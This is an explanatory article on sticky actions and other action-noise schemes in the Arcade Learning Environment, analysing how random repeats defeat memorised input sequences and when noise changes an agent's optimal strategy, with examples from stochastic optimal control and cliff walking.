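# Sticky actions and random action noise as limits on machine precision

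## Deterministic games, memorised inputs and the sticky-action rule

Sticky actions randomly interfere with the controls of a video game that a computer program is learning to play. At each time step, the game either carries out the program's latest action or, with a fixed probability, repeats the action it last carried out. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) proposed the rule for Atari 2600 games in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*. These games have almost no randomness of their own, so a program could earn a high score by replaying a memorised series of joystick movements. Random repeats spoil such a replay. They also make every player's timing slightly unreliable, which raises the broader questions of whether random noise can hold a machine to something like human precision, and whether a machine that learns under noise ends up playing differently or plays the same way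 with more mistakes.

### The Arcade Learning Environment

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Over many attempts it adjusts its policy, its rule for picking actions, to collect as much reward as possible. In a video game the reward is usually the change in the score.

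*The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the software that made Atari games a standard test for agents. The software, known as ALE, is a layer on top of Stella, an open-source emulator of the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The console has 128 bytes of working memory, and its joystick and single button allow 18 distinct actions. In real time, the emulator produces 60 frames a second. A frame is one screen image, and an agent can change its input at most once per frame.

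Agents rarely choose a new action on every frame. Under a frame skip of k, the agent chooses an action once and the environment applies it for k frames. Bellemare and colleagues used a skip of five, which gives 12 decisions a second. A skip of four is also common and gives 15.

Every game in the ALE starts in the same state, and the original console had no source of randomness. In almost all of the games, the same inputs on the same frames therefore produce the same screens and the same score. *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how programmers in the 1970s and 1980s worked around this. A typical game had a routine that generated a random-looking series of numbers from a seed, a starting value fixed in the cartridge. The programmers made the game draw a number from the routine on every frame, including the frames of the title screen.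 Because a person takes an unpredictable amount of time to begin playing, the routine would be at an unpredictable point in its series when play began. Other games used the player's actions during play for randomness.

The games' randomness came from the imprecise timing of human players. A program that presses start on exactly the same frame every time removes it. But Giacobbe and Kroening (2021) note in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* that Stella can fill the console's memory with random values at start-up, using a seed from the computer's clock, so strictly speaking the games are deterministic only for a given seed.

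### Playing without looking

An open-loop policy is a fixed sequence of actions that the agent plays without observing the game's state. A closed-loop policy chooses each action based on what the agent currently observes. In most real tasks only closed-loop policies work, because the same situation never recurs exactly. In a deterministic game, an open-loop policy can do as well as any other if the agent has found a good sequence and repeats it with every action on the right frame.

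Even the simplest open-loop policy can score about as well as a beginner in some games. Bellemare and colleagues tested an agent that held one action for a whole game, and the best score that any single action achieved was 650 points in Asterix and 160 in Seaquest. A beginner who had never played Atari 2600 games averaged 620 and 156. The researchers also tested an agent that kept to a fixed action 95% of the time and otherwise acted at random. Its best scores were 338 in Asterix, roughly half the single-action score, and 451 in Seaquest, nearly three times the single-action score.

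Learning algorithms also produce unintended open-loop policies. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) presents a method for reducing a trained neural network to a small diagram of states and transitions. For Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the diagram showed a policy that pressed Up at every step. For Bowling, it showed an opening sequence followed by a repeating loop. Neither policy used the screen image, though for Bowling this was not obvious from watching the agent play.

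The ALE makes good sequences easier to find because it can save the complete state of the emulator and return to it later. A program can try an input, see what happens, go back and try another. Bellemare and colleagues used this for planning algorithms, which search ahead in the emulator before each move. In Asterix, their better planner scored 290,700, against 987 for their best learning agent. The planner took about 15 seconds to choose each action, but in a deterministic game someone could record its actions and play them back at full speed.

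A memorising agent is one whose score depends on this kind of exact replay. Machado and colleagues built one, the Brute, to show how well the method could perform, then proposed sticky actions as the remedy.

### The rule and the delays it produces

Write a_t for the action the agent chooses at time step t, A_t for the action the environment carries out, and ς for the stickiness, the probability of a repeat. The rule is:

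A_t = a_t with probability 1 − ς
A_t = A_{t−1} with probability ς

The usual value of ς is 0.25, and in the ALE a time step is one frame.

Suppose the agent has been moving left, now chooses right, and keeps choosing right. If no repeat occurs on the first frame, the change takes effect at once. The change comes exactly k frames late if a repeat occurs on k frames in a row but not on the next. The draws are independent, so the probability of a delay of k frames is ς^k(1 − ς). (The 2017 preprint by Machado and colleagues gives (1 − ς)^k ς, which must be a slip, since at k = 0 and ς = 0.25 it would give a new action only a 25% chance of taking effect immediately.) At ς = 0.25 the delays are as follows.

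| Delay in frames | Delay in milliseconds | Probability | Probability of a longer delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 0.1875 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 0.047 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.012 | 0.004 |

The mean of this distribution is ς/(1 − ς), or one third of a frame, which at 60 frames a second is 5.6 milliseconds. The standard deviation is √ς/(1 − ς), or 0.67 of a frame, about 11 milliseconds. Even delays this short make a long replay unlikely to run exactly as written. If the action changes n times, the probability that it does is 0.75^n, which is under 6% for ten changes and about 0.3% for twenty.

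Under the sticky-action rule, if the agent presses the fire button for a single frame, there is a 25% chance that the press never reaches the game. If it does reach the game, the release may come late, so the press lasts 1.33 frames on average. The two effects cancel, and the expected length of the press is still exactly one frame. Sticky actions only shift the boundaries between actions and never introduce one that the agent did not choose a moment earlier.

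Sticky actions also leave some open-loop policies unaffected. Hausknecht and Stone point out in a footnote that random repeats would not affect a policy that only ever selects one action. The Freeway policy that always presses Up would therefore work as before, since repeating Up in place of Up changes nothing. The rule penalises an agent for depending on exact timing, and an agent can ignore the screen without doing so.

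According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, part of the current ALE documentation, 0.25 was chosen as the highest value at which human play-testers could not detect any delay in the controls. This is evidence about perception and does not show how precisely people can time a button press. Nothing in the original proposal presents the rule as a model of human hands. Giacobbe and Kroening write that sticky actions "in some sense" mimic imperfect human timing, because a person cannot reliably trigger an action on one particular frame. The resemblance is loose, since a repeat can only make an input late, whereas a person who anticipates an event may also press too early. Whether 11 milliseconds is close to the scatter of real human timing would have to be measured.

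### Other kinds of noise, and the edge of the pyramid

Sticky actions are one kind of action noise, meaning any random difference between the action an agent chooses and the action the environment carries out. Researchers had tried several other ways to vary Atari games before 2017, some of which change only the start of the game.

The simplest method is to begin each game with a random number of no-ops, inputs that do nothing. Thirty is a common maximum, though Hausknecht and Stone used a version of the ALE that drew a number between 0 and 499. The game is still deterministic once play begins, so an agent facing 31 possible starts could in principle store 31 sequences and look at the screen once to choose the right one. Machado and colleagues also note that the method has no effect in Freeway, but Hausknecht and Stone found that random starts changed their memorising agent's score in every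 game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. Their much longer random waits may explain the difference.

Human starts are a more elaborate method, in which the environment takes the agent to a point that a person reached in a recorded game, and the agent plays on from there. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nair, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) evaluated its agents this way. Human starts test an agent in more varied situations, but scores from different starting points are hard to compare. For example, a full game of Pong is worth 21 points, which an agent that takes over late in the game cannot reach. Here too, everything after the start is deterministic.

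Methods that act throughout the game differ mainly in how much control they leave to the agent, and Machado and colleagues illustrate this with the game Q\*bert. The player's character hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life if it hops off the edge. An agent hopping towards a cube on the edge must stop pressing in that direction before the character is ready to hop again.

Under sticky actions, the agent can switch to a no-op shortly before landing. If it requests the no-op on each of the last four frames up to the landing, the probability that the old direction is still being applied at the landing is 0.25^4, or about 0.4%. Switching earlier can make this probability arbitrarily small, but not zero.

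Random delays remove this option. If the environment is already set to continue the current action for some number of frames, the no-op has no effect until those frames have passed, however early the agent requests it, and the character is more likely to go over the edge.

With uniformly random noise, the environment occasionally replaces the agent's chosen action with a random legal one. An advantage is that this resembles how many agents explore during training, when they act at random on a small fraction of steps. A character on the edge of the pyramid is in danger for as long as it stands there, because the random action on any frame may be the fatal direction. Letting go early does not protect it, so the agent's only defence is to stay away from edges.

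Random frame skip is the method most similar to sticky actions. Each action the agent chooses lasts for a random number of frames, which was two, three or four in older versions of the Atari environments. A new action always starts immediately, so the agent has perfect reaction time whenever it can act, but it cannot respond to events while an action is still running. Giacobbe and Kroening point out that random frame skip has a maximum length, while a run of sticky repeats can in theory go on for ever.

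A fixed delay limits how fast an agent can respond to surprises, but not how precise it can be. If every input takes effect exactly five frames after the agent chooses it, the agent has a reaction delay, a lag between an event in the game and the earliest moment its response can take effect. The environment is still deterministic, so a memorised sequence that has worked once will work every time. An agent that can predict what is coming can choose each input five frames sooner to make up for the delay.

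Random starts do not change the edge of the pyramid in Q\*bert. Machado and colleagues saw this as a real drawback, because the game has a bug that an agent can exploit with a perfectly timed series of inputs, and random starts do not rule that out.

Some newer games need no added noise. *Dark Souls*, a modern action game, runs on a computer whose timing varies from moment to moment. *DSLE* (2026), which turns the game's boss fights into a test for learning agents, reports an experiment in which ten runs began from the same saved state and repeated the same cycle of attacking, moving forward, attacking and rolling for up to 200 steps. The runs first differed in the player's and boss's health at step 12, and the fights ended between steps 134 and 200. Such noise discourages memorising without extra work for the designer, but nobody can set its size or reproduce it exactly on another machine.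 Sticky actions have a single adjustable number and are repeatable given the seed.

### How the same stickiness can give different amounts of noise

Two experiments that both report a stickiness of 0.25 can disturb their agents quite differently, depending largely on whether the random draw happens on every frame or once per decision. The ALE draws on every frame, inside the frame skip. With a skip of four, the agent's choice is in force for four frames, and the chance that the game never executes it is 0.25^4, or 1 in 256. *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.atari_wrappers*, from Stable-Baselines3, a library of ready-made learning algorithms, also draws on every frame but leaves sticky actions off by default.

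Gymnasium, a general toolkit for reinforcement-learning environments, has a sticky-action wrapper that works with any task. In the Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action*, a random draw decides whether to repeat the previous action once each time the agent acts. If a researcher puts this wrapper around a game that already skips four frames, a repeat replaces all four frames of the agent's decision. The agent then loses one changed decision in four, compared with one in 256 under the per-frame rule. The mean delay rises fourfold to 22 milliseconds, and the standard deviation to 44. Since version 1.1.0, the code has also had an option to make each repeat last for several steps. The agent cannot cancel a long repeat, which brings back the random delays that Machado and colleagues wanted to avoid.

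The choice of which action to repeat also matters. The ALE repeats the action it last executed, whereas Hausknecht and Stone had proposed repeating the action the agent last requested. The two rules can produce different delays, although Machado and colleagues treat them as equivalent. If an agent switches from left to right and keeps choosing right, the ALE's rule can repeat left for many frames. Under Hausknecht and Stone's rule, the last request is already "right" by the second frame, so the delay never exceeds one frame and the distribution of delays has no long tail.

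Hausknecht and Stone also asked whether a random action should overwrite the agent's choice or be inserted after it. Overwriting keeps a script on time but loses some of its inputs. Insertion preserves every input, but each extra action delays the rest of the script, so the timing errors accumulate.

A longer frame skip makes the delay from sticky actions smaller relative to the time between decisions. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) describes Atari experiments at the standard stickiness of 0.25 in which two layers of software each skipped four frames, for an effective skip of 16. The average delay is still a third of a frame, which is about 8% of the interval between decisions with a skip of four but only 2% with a skip of 16. At a skip of 16, the agent makes fewer than four decisions a second, so it cannot play precisely even without sticky actions, and they reduce its precision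 only slightly further.

### Current settings

The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists the current defaults. The v5 versions of the Atari games have a stickiness of 0.25 and a frame skip of four, while the v4 versions have a stickiness of 0. Since release 0.11, the software has registered only two versions of each game by default, v5 and a v4 version without frame skip, so a researcher who picks an environment by name also chooses whether actions are sticky.

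Recent papers differ in whether they use sticky actions. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows the protocol of Machado and colleagues as written, with a 0.25 probability that the last executed action repeats on the next frame and all 18 actions available in every game. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses sticky actions in some of its Pong runs but in none of its Breakout runs. The notes beside the runs without sticky actions read "opponent reactive" and "ball reactive", apparently as a reason for leaving them out. This is not a strong reason, because in a deterministic emulator an opponent that reacts to the player will react in the same way to the same inputs, and a replay would still succeed.

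Some researchers change the learning algorithm itself to account for noise. In *OPTS-TTPO*, Lu, Weng and colleagues (2026) train agents by trying several continuations from the same point in a game. In deterministic tasks, they credit an action with the result of the best continuation that followed it. In Atari games with sticky actions, they use the average instead, because the best of several noisy outcomes may be due to luck.

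### Worse execution or a different strategy

Machado and colleagues wanted sticky actions to leave each game's difficulty unchanged, so that algorithms that did not exploit determinism would not perform worse. But Hausknecht and Stone held that any randomness imposed from outside the game must lower a learning agent's performance. The Farama Foundation warns that a stickiness of 0.25 can lower scores and advises users to compare training curves only between runs with the same settings.

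These statements all concern the score, which can fall for two reasons. One is execution loss, the score that a fixed strategy loses under added noise. An agent that keeps hopping along the edge of the pyramid as before, and now sometimes falls off, suffers this loss. The other is strategy change, a difference in what the agent tries to do (its route, target, timing or the risks it accepts) because it learned under noise. The agent that lets go of the joystick a few frames early has changed its timing, and one that learned to keep to the middle of the pyramid would have changed its route. Does a one-in-four chance of repeating the last action only make the old strategy harder to carry out, or does it also change which strategy is worth learning?

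## When noise changes the best strategy: the mathematical analysis

Two subtractions separate execution loss from strategy change. Let J(π, ς) be the expected score of policy π at stickiness ς, meaning its average over many games. Let π₀ be the best policy without noise and π_ς the best policy at stickiness ς. Then:

Execution cost = J(π₀, 0) − J(π₀, ς)
Relearning gain = J(π_ς, ς) − J(π₀, ς)

The execution cost is the execution loss of the noise-free policy. The relearning gain is the part of that loss an agent recovers by learning a policy suited to the noise. The execution cost minus the relearning gain is how much noise lowers the best attainable score, J(π₀, 0) − J(π_ς, ς).

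If a researcher trains one agent without noise and another with it, then scores each under its own training conditions, the comparison measures only this fall in score. Machado and colleagues did this with the learning algorithm Sarsa(λ), using hand-designed descriptions of the screen. Its average score in Asterix was 4,173 without sticky actions and 3,411 with them. Interpreting the difference also requires the first agent's score when it plays with sticky actions. If that were also about 3,411, relearning would have gained nothing, whereas if it were 500, relearning would have gained almost 3,000 points and the second agent must be playing differently.

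In a deterministic game, the relearning gain always lies between zero and the execution cost. It cannot be negative, because π_ς is by definition at least as good as π₀ under noise. It cannot exceed the execution cost, because the game still receives a sequence of legal actions under sticky actions, and no such sequence scores more than J(π₀, 0). A fall of zero therefore means only that the cost and the gain are equal. Both may be zero, or the agent may have replaced a plan that is sensitive to noise with a less sensitive one that scores just as well. These limits apply to the best possible policies, and the measured scores of trained agents can fall outside them by chance. DQN, which learns from screen images with a neural network, averaged 1,397 in Seaquest without sticky actions and 1,431 with them, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

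The relearning gain is closely related to a measure from operations research, the mathematics of planning, called the value of the stochastic solution. *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) defines it as the expected result of the best plan for uncertain conditions, minus that of a plan made by replacing every uncertain quantity with its average. The second plan assumes average conditions, whereas π₀ assumes no noise at all. According to *A Multi-Stage Stochastic Programming Approach to Epidemic Resource Allocation with Equity Considerations* (2021), which credits the measure to a 1982 paper by Birge, a small value suggests that planning for the average may be good enough.

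The two plans can differ even when the value is small. *Stochastic Distribution Network Reconfiguration under Load Uncertainty* (2026) compares electricity network layouts planned for average demand with layouts planned for a range of possible demands. In five networks the two layouts differed, but their power losses were nearly equal, with a difference of 0.0006% in one network. Some of the differences had the wrong sign, which the paper attributes to approximations in the calculation. A positive relearning gain therefore proves that the noise-free strategy is no longer the best one. When the gain is near zero, a researcher has to look at what the agent does to find out whether its strategy has changed.

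### A plan with timing windows

An input's timing window is the number of consecutive frames in which it still has its intended effect. Suppose that a plan needs n changes of action, each with a window of w frames, and that missing any window ruins the plan. If the agent requests each change on the first frame of its window, the change comes too late only when repeats occur on all w frames, which has probability ς^w. The plan then succeeds with probability:

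P = (1 − ς^w)^n

At a stickiness of 0.25, a plan with ten inputs succeeds with probability 0.056 if each input's window is one frame long, or about 17 milliseconds. The probability rises to 0.52 with two-frame windows and 0.85 with three-frame windows.

Now suppose this precise plan scores 1,000 points if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, while a safe plan scores 200 points with or without noise. In the noise-free game, the precise plan is always better. At a stickiness of 0.25, the safe plan is better if the precise plan needs six or more one-frame inputs. With two-frame windows, the precise plan remains better up to 24 inputs, and with three-frame windows, up to 102.

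| One-frame inputs | Precise plan's average score under noise | Better plan under noise | Execution cost | Relearning gain | Fall in best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 237 | precise | 763 | 0 | 763 |
| 6 | 178 | safe | 822 | 22 | 800 |
| 10 | 56 | safe | 944 | 144 | 800 |
| 20 | 3 | safe | 997 | 197 | 800 |

With ten inputs, the precise plan's score drops from 1,000 to 56, an execution loss of 944. Switching to the safe plan recovers 144 of that (the relearning gain), so the observed fall is 800. This is close to the fall of 763 for a plan with five inputs, where the agent should not change its strategy. From six inputs upwards, the observed fall is always 800, even though the relearning gain rises from 22 to nearly 200.

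With ten one-frame inputs, the best plan switches abruptly at a stickiness of about 0.149. The precise plan is worth more than 200 points below that level and less than 200 above it. As stickiness rises, the best attainable score declines smoothly to 200 and stays there, with no jump when the plan switches.

Noise can also change the best timing within a plan. Suppose that the windows are three frames long and that an agent trained without noise has learned to press on the last frame of each. Without noise, all three frames work equally well. Under sticky actions, each press on the last frame succeeds only 75% of the time, and a ten-input plan averages 56 points. If the agent relearned to press two frames earlier each time, it would average 854, a gain of about 800 points, while following the same route to the same target. The definition of execution cost also has a weakness. When several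 policies tie for best without noise, the cost depends on which one the agent happened to learn. In this example, it is 944 for pressing on the last frame and 146 for pressing on the first.

This analysis assumes that the agent has one attempt. If it can retry without penalty until it succeeds, a plan with a 5.6% chance takes about 18 attempts on average and always scores 1,000 points in the end. The precise plan is then the best one with or without noise. Even four attempts without penalty give a 21% chance of at least one success, which is worth slightly more than the safe plan. If retries are unlimited but each attempt loses points, the precise plan remains better as long as the deduction is below about 45 points per attempt. A game in which each failure loses one of a few lives falls between the single-attempt and unlimited-retry cases. When failure carries little penalty, noise slows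 down an agent that depends on frame-perfect inputs but gives it no reason to change its strategy.

### The drunken spider

Optimal control theory studies how best to steer a moving system, and it offers a more physical version of the choice between a precise plan and a safe one. Kappen (2008), in *Path integrals and symmetry breaking for optimal control theory*, describes a drunken spider that has to get home to the other side of a lake. It can take a narrow bridge straight there or walk the long way around the lake.

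The spider moves forward at a constant speed and controls only its sideways movement. Its penalty at each moment is half the square of its sideways speed, and the penalty for entering the water is infinite. Random pushes move it left or right, with variance ν per unit of time. The bridge is 0.2 units wide and takes four units of time to cross, and the end of the lake is six units to one side. If the spider doesn't steer, its sideways drift during the crossing has a standard deviation of 0.06 at ν = 0.001, which is less than the bridge's half-width of 0.1. At ν = 0.1 the standard deviation is 0.63, about six times the half-width.

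Kappen computed the lowest expected cost from each starting position. At ν = 0.001, the best route was the shortest, as it would be without noise. At ν = 0.1, simulated spiders that took the bridge fell off almost every time, and the best route went around the lake. It also kept well away from the bank, because a spider walking close to the water could still stumble in.

The noise level at which the detour becomes better is less certain than this result suggests. Kappen estimated the costs from 1,000 simulated paths per starting point, and the paths over the bridge did not steer back to the middle when they strayed, whereas an optimal controller would. In Kappen's theory, the cost of staying on the bridge is −ν times the logarithm of the probability that an unsteered spider would stay on by luck. At ν = 0.1 this probability is about e⁻⁴⁹, so 1,000 simulations are far too few to expect even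 one spider to stay on, but the cost is only about 4.9. The sideways walk to the end of the lake alone costs 18, without counting the rest of the way home. A spider that starts in front of the bridge and keeps correcting its course should therefore still cross at ν = 0.1. Because the cost of staying on rises with the square of ν, the detour becomes better at a noise level somewhat above 0.2. Kappen's main point still holds, but an agent that can correct errors as they happen can tolerate more noise before it needs a different route.

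Ha, Park and Choi (2016), in *Topology-Guided Path Integral Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control in Cluttered Environment*, tested a similar problem in simulations where the robot did steer back on course. It could reach its goal through a narrow slit or by a longer way around. With their planning method, the average path length was 4.5 at a noise setting of 0.05 and 4.9 at 0.1, which means the robot usually went through the slit. At 0.3, the average rose to 11.1 because the robot took the detour. The detour only partly offset the effect of the added noise, and the success rate still fell from 100% to 41%.

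Another planner in the same experiment produced paths of about 10 units even at the lowest noise level, where the short route was safe, apparently because its search had settled on the wrong route. An agent taking the longer route is therefore weak evidence that noise caused the choice, unless the same agent takes the short route when there is no noise.

Ha and colleagues also simulated a drone flying between buildings, and compared a controller that could choose a new route with one that followed a fixed path. As they raised the noise from 0.03 to 0.1, the first controller's flights lengthened from 63 to 126 units, and its success rate fell from 100% to 53%. The fixed-path controller's flights stayed at about 65 units, and its success rate fell from 46% to 6%. This comes close to comparing relearning directly with carrying on as before, but the change of route does not explain the whole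 gap in success rates. At the lowest noise level, the first controller was already ahead by 54 percentage points although the two flew almost equally far, so it must have been steering better along much the same route.

### Delaying a choice

Noise can also change when an agent should commit itself. In another of Kappen's examples, a particle moves steadily towards a wall with two tiny slits, one unit above and one unit below the centre line, and has to pass through either of them. Let x be its height and T the time left before it reaches the wall. The best steering speed is:

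u = (1/T) × (tanh(x/(νT)) − x)

The function tanh is close to its argument for small values and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. Without noise, the tanh term is 1 if the particle is above the centre and −1 if it is below, so the particle should head for the nearer slit at once. With noise, the formula for a particle near the centre is approximately u = (x/T) × (1/(νT) − 1). While νT is greater than 1, the bracket is negative and the best steering pushes the particle back towards the centre, between the slits. Once νT drops below 1, the bracket is positive and the best steering pushes the particle away from the centre, towards the nearer slit.

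At the critical moment, the variance of the random drift still to come, νT, equals the squared distance from the centre to a slit, which is 1. Before then, drift alone is likely to carry the particle as far as one of the slits, so effort spent steering towards one would probably be wasted. Steering towards one slit should begin one unit of time before the wall at ν = 1, and two units before at ν = 0.5. In a game, an agent with noisy movement might similarly stay between two ladders for longer before running for one of them. This delay would be a change of strategy even though no danger is involved, and it would be easy to mistake for indecision or slow reactions.

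van den Broek, Wiegerinck and Kappen (2012), in *Risk Sensitive Path Integral Control*, repeated the analysis for agents that care about risk as well as about the average cost. When reaching a slit mattered enough, the moment of choice stayed at νT = 1 whatever the agent's attitude to risk. With two threats to avoid in place of two targets, the pattern reversed. Early on, the best plan was to move outwards and escape both threats. Later, an agent still in the middle did best to stay there, because getting past either threat had become too risky.

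Attitude to risk did matter when a target lay directly beside a threat. Over 1,000 simulated runs for each setting, the more cautious agents usually did slightly worse but had fewer very bad runs. Attitude to risk makes no difference in a deterministic game, but once there is noise, the best policy depends on what the agent is trying to maximise. In the timing example, the precise plan with five one-frame inputs has the higher average, 237 against 200, but it scores nothing in three games out of four, so a cautious player would already have switched to the safe plan.

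### The cliff and the agent's own random moves

The Farama Foundation's *Cliff Walking* environment, adapted from Sutton and Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, is a standard reinforcement learning example of a risky short route. The agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid with four rows and twelve columns. The goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between the two corners are a cliff. The agent loses one point for each ordinary move. If it steps off the cliff, it loses 100 points and returns to the start. The shortest route takes 13 moves: one up, eleven to the right along the edge, and one down.

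In the textbook's version, two agents learn this task while making a random move 10% of the time to explore. One uses Q-learning, which values each move as if the agent will choose the best available moves afterwards. The other uses Sarsa, which values each move according to what the agent actually does next, including its random moves. The Q-learning agent learns to walk along the edge and occasionally falls off. The Sarsa agent learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid and scores better during training.

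The expected losses justify Sarsa's safer path. One random move in four goes down, so an agent on the edge has a 2.5% chance of falling at each step and about a 22% chance over the ten squares. Each fall loses 100 points, so the expected loss is more than 20 points, whereas the safer rows take only two or four extra moves.

John (1994), in *When the Best Move Isn't Optimal*, had already discussed this effect of exploration in Q-learning. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, credit him and Sutton and Barto with identifying it, and give a three-state example. In one state, going right is worth 75.8 and going left 74.9 if the agent never explores. If half of its moves are exploratory, the values become 58.6 and 58.8, because going right leads to a state where a random move can lose a lot of reward. Exploration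 lowers the value of going right by 17.2, but going left is now better by only 0.2. A researcher who looked only at scores would almost certainly miss a difference this small.

Singh and colleagues also proved that, for agents that store a separate value for each state and action, Sarsa converges to the ordinary noise-free optimum if exploration fades slowly enough. If exploration never stops, Sarsa can converge to the policy that is best given that exploration. An agent that becomes cautious because of its own exploration can therefore lose that caution as exploration fades.

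Sticky actions differ from exploration because the randomness is in the environment. When a Q-learning agent requests a move and the environment repeats the previous one, the agent observes the result of the repeat. Over many attempts, its estimate of the requested move's value comes to include the chance of a repeat, whereas it leaves out the agent's own random moves. The Farama Foundation's version of the cliff has an option that also adds randomness to the environment, which is off by default. With this "slippery" movement turned on, the player sometimes moves at right angles to the intended direction. Pressing right along the edge then becomes dangerous under either learning rule, but pressing up remains safe because the player can only slip sideways.

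### When the best rule ignores the noise

In a large class of problems, noise worsens the score but doesn't change the best policy. These problems are linear, meaning that the system's movement is a weighted sum of its position and the steering applied, and their costs are quadratic, meaning that they grow with the square of the error and of the effort. The noise is additive, so its random pushes are typically the same size whatever the controller does.

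Kappen works through a simple case. A particle at position x should finish near zero at time t_f. Its final cost is ½αx², and steering at speed u costs ½Ru² per unit of time. The best steering is:

u = −αx / (R + α(t_f − t))

Noise adds the term ½νR log(1 + α(t_f − t)/R) to the expected cost. Doubling the noise level ν doubles this term, and no change of steering can reduce it, so the execution cost is positive. The relearning gain is exactly zero because the optimal steering does not depend on ν.

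Suppose an agent at distance x from a target makes a single correction u, and noise with mean zero and variance s² then shifts the result. The expected squared error is (x + u)² + s². The agent cannot influence s², so the best correction is u = −x at any noise level. This holds for a closed-loop rule, where the agent observes its position before each correction. Noise changes the agent's path but not its best response to each position. With an open-loop sequence, where the corrections are fixed in advance, errors would accumulate.

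Each of the earlier examples breaks at least one of the conditions. The penalty jumps suddenly at the edge of a bridge or cliff, so a small error toward the edge is much worse than an equal error away from it, and the agent does better to aim away from the edge. The penalty also jumps at the edge of a timing window. The spider and the particle also have two separate routes. Kappen notes that when there is only one good route, one can often ignore random fluctuations when working out the best control. With several routes, noise can raise the penalty for one far more than for another and so reverse their ranking.

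The third exception is noise that grows with effort. If the random error in the single-move example has a standard deviation of c times the size of the correction, the expected squared error becomes (x + u)² + c²u². The best correction is u = −x/(1 + c²). With c = 0.5, the agent should correct only 80% of the error, because beyond that point a larger move adds more expected squared error through noise than it removes. This holds even though the cost function is smooth and there is only one route.

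### Why sticky actions favour plans with few changes

Sticky actions resemble noise that grows with effort, if effort means changing the input. Repeats are harmless while an agent keeps choosing the same action, as in Freeway. If an agent holds the joystick to the right for 60 frames, sticky actions can delay the start of the movement but have no effect after that. If the environment instead replaced a quarter of the agent's actions with uniformly random ones from the full set of 18, about 14 of the 60 frames would have the wrong input.

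The number n in the timing formula therefore counts changes of action with a limited window, so the length of the plan does not matter in itself. If one plan scores 1,000 points when it succeeds and needs ten one-frame changes, and another scores 400 and needs three, they average 56 and 169 points at a stickiness of 0.25. The second plan is better however long it takes, if taking longer carries no penalty. Changes that can safely come late lower the average score very little, so an agent can protect itself by moving its changes to places where a delay is harmless.

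Under the sticky-action rule, the cliff causes almost no trouble. Suppose the environment repeats the previous move with probability 0.25 at every step. An agent that follows the edge changes direction only twice, and a repeat at either turn cannot make it fall. When it first tries to go right, a repeat moves it further up, away from the cliff. When it tries to go down at the far end, a repeat pushes it against the right-hand wall. Between the turns it is already moving right, so a repeat changes nothing. The trip takes 14 moves on average, one more than without noise. The route along the edge is still the best, so even a perfect learner would gain nothing from the safer rows that Sarsa chose under a 10% chance of random moves.

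A slightly different map would reverse this conclusion. If a wall forced the agent to move down onto the edge and then turn right, the downward move would repeat one time in four and send the agent over the cliff. The agent would then have good reason to look for another route.

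## Tests on agents that memorise input sequences

Researchers first experimented with random repeats to find a form of noise that would defeat agents that replay memorised inputs without affecting other agents. This was a narrower problem than whether noise changes the best strategy. They needed a memorising agent to test the noise on.

### Two evolved agents

Hausknecht and Stone already had two suitable agents from an earlier project, in which Hausknecht and others had produced Atari players by neuroevolution. In this method, a program repeatedly varies a population of neural networks at random and keeps those that score best. One agent, memorizing-NEAT, had evolved in fully deterministic games. The other, randomized-NEAT, had evolved in the same games with a 0.5% chance on each frame that a random action would replace its own. At 60 frames a second, this means one random action every 3.3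 seconds on average, and only about one ten-second stretch in twenty has none. A network that depended on a long, exact sequence of actions would usually have scored badly under these conditions, so the program would have tended to discard it.

Both agents then played all 61 games that the ALE supported at the time, with three kinds of noise: a random wait at the start, random actions during play, and random repeats of the last requested action. Hausknecht and Stone considered noise good if it lowered the scores of memorizing-NEAT but not those of randomized-NEAT.

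Random waits did not meet the second half of the criterion, because they hurt randomized-NEAT badly enough for Hausknecht and Stone to suggest that the method may be too harsh. Random actions ruined memorizing-NEAT's scores even at a probability of 0.5%, a tenth of the 5% that other researchers were using. Random repeats did just as much damage to memorizing-NEAT but had very little effect on randomized-NEAT, so they met the criterion best. This is probably because a repeat only prolongs an input the agent just chose, whereas a random action can be the opposite of what the situation requires.

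Randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions, but never with repeated actions or random waits. It also tolerated repeated actions but not unfamiliar starting positions, so evolving under one kind of noise had not made it robust in general.

Its tolerance also came with lower scores than memorizing-NEAT achieved in the deterministic games. This may be partly because the noise put the best exact sequences out of reach, and partly because noise makes evolution less efficient, since a network can survive a round through luck. The experiment cannot separate these two effects. It also doesn't show the loss in points, because Hausknecht and Stone converted all scores to z-scores, which measure how far a result lies from the game's average in units of the typical spread. They did this separately for each figure and evaluated each agent once per game in each setting, so comparisons between the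 three kinds of noise are approximate.

The experiment has an advantage over most later ones because Memorizing-NEAT evolved without noise and then played with noise added, so the drop in its score directly measures the points lost to imperfect execution.

### Slow agents can memorise too

Evolved agents of this kind had also found strategies that relied on superhuman reflexes in Bowling, Kung Fu Master, Video Pinball and Beam Rider. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015), in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari*, pointed out that a long frame skip prevents such strategies. They evolved agents for six games with skips of 0, 20, 60 and 180 frames. Pong and Breakout needed short skips, and agents with a skip of 180 always scored zero in Breakout. But in Seaquest the best agents skipped 180 frames, making one decision every three seconds. Their best games averaged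 2,258 points over five runs, compared with an average of 1,705 for the version of DQN available then.

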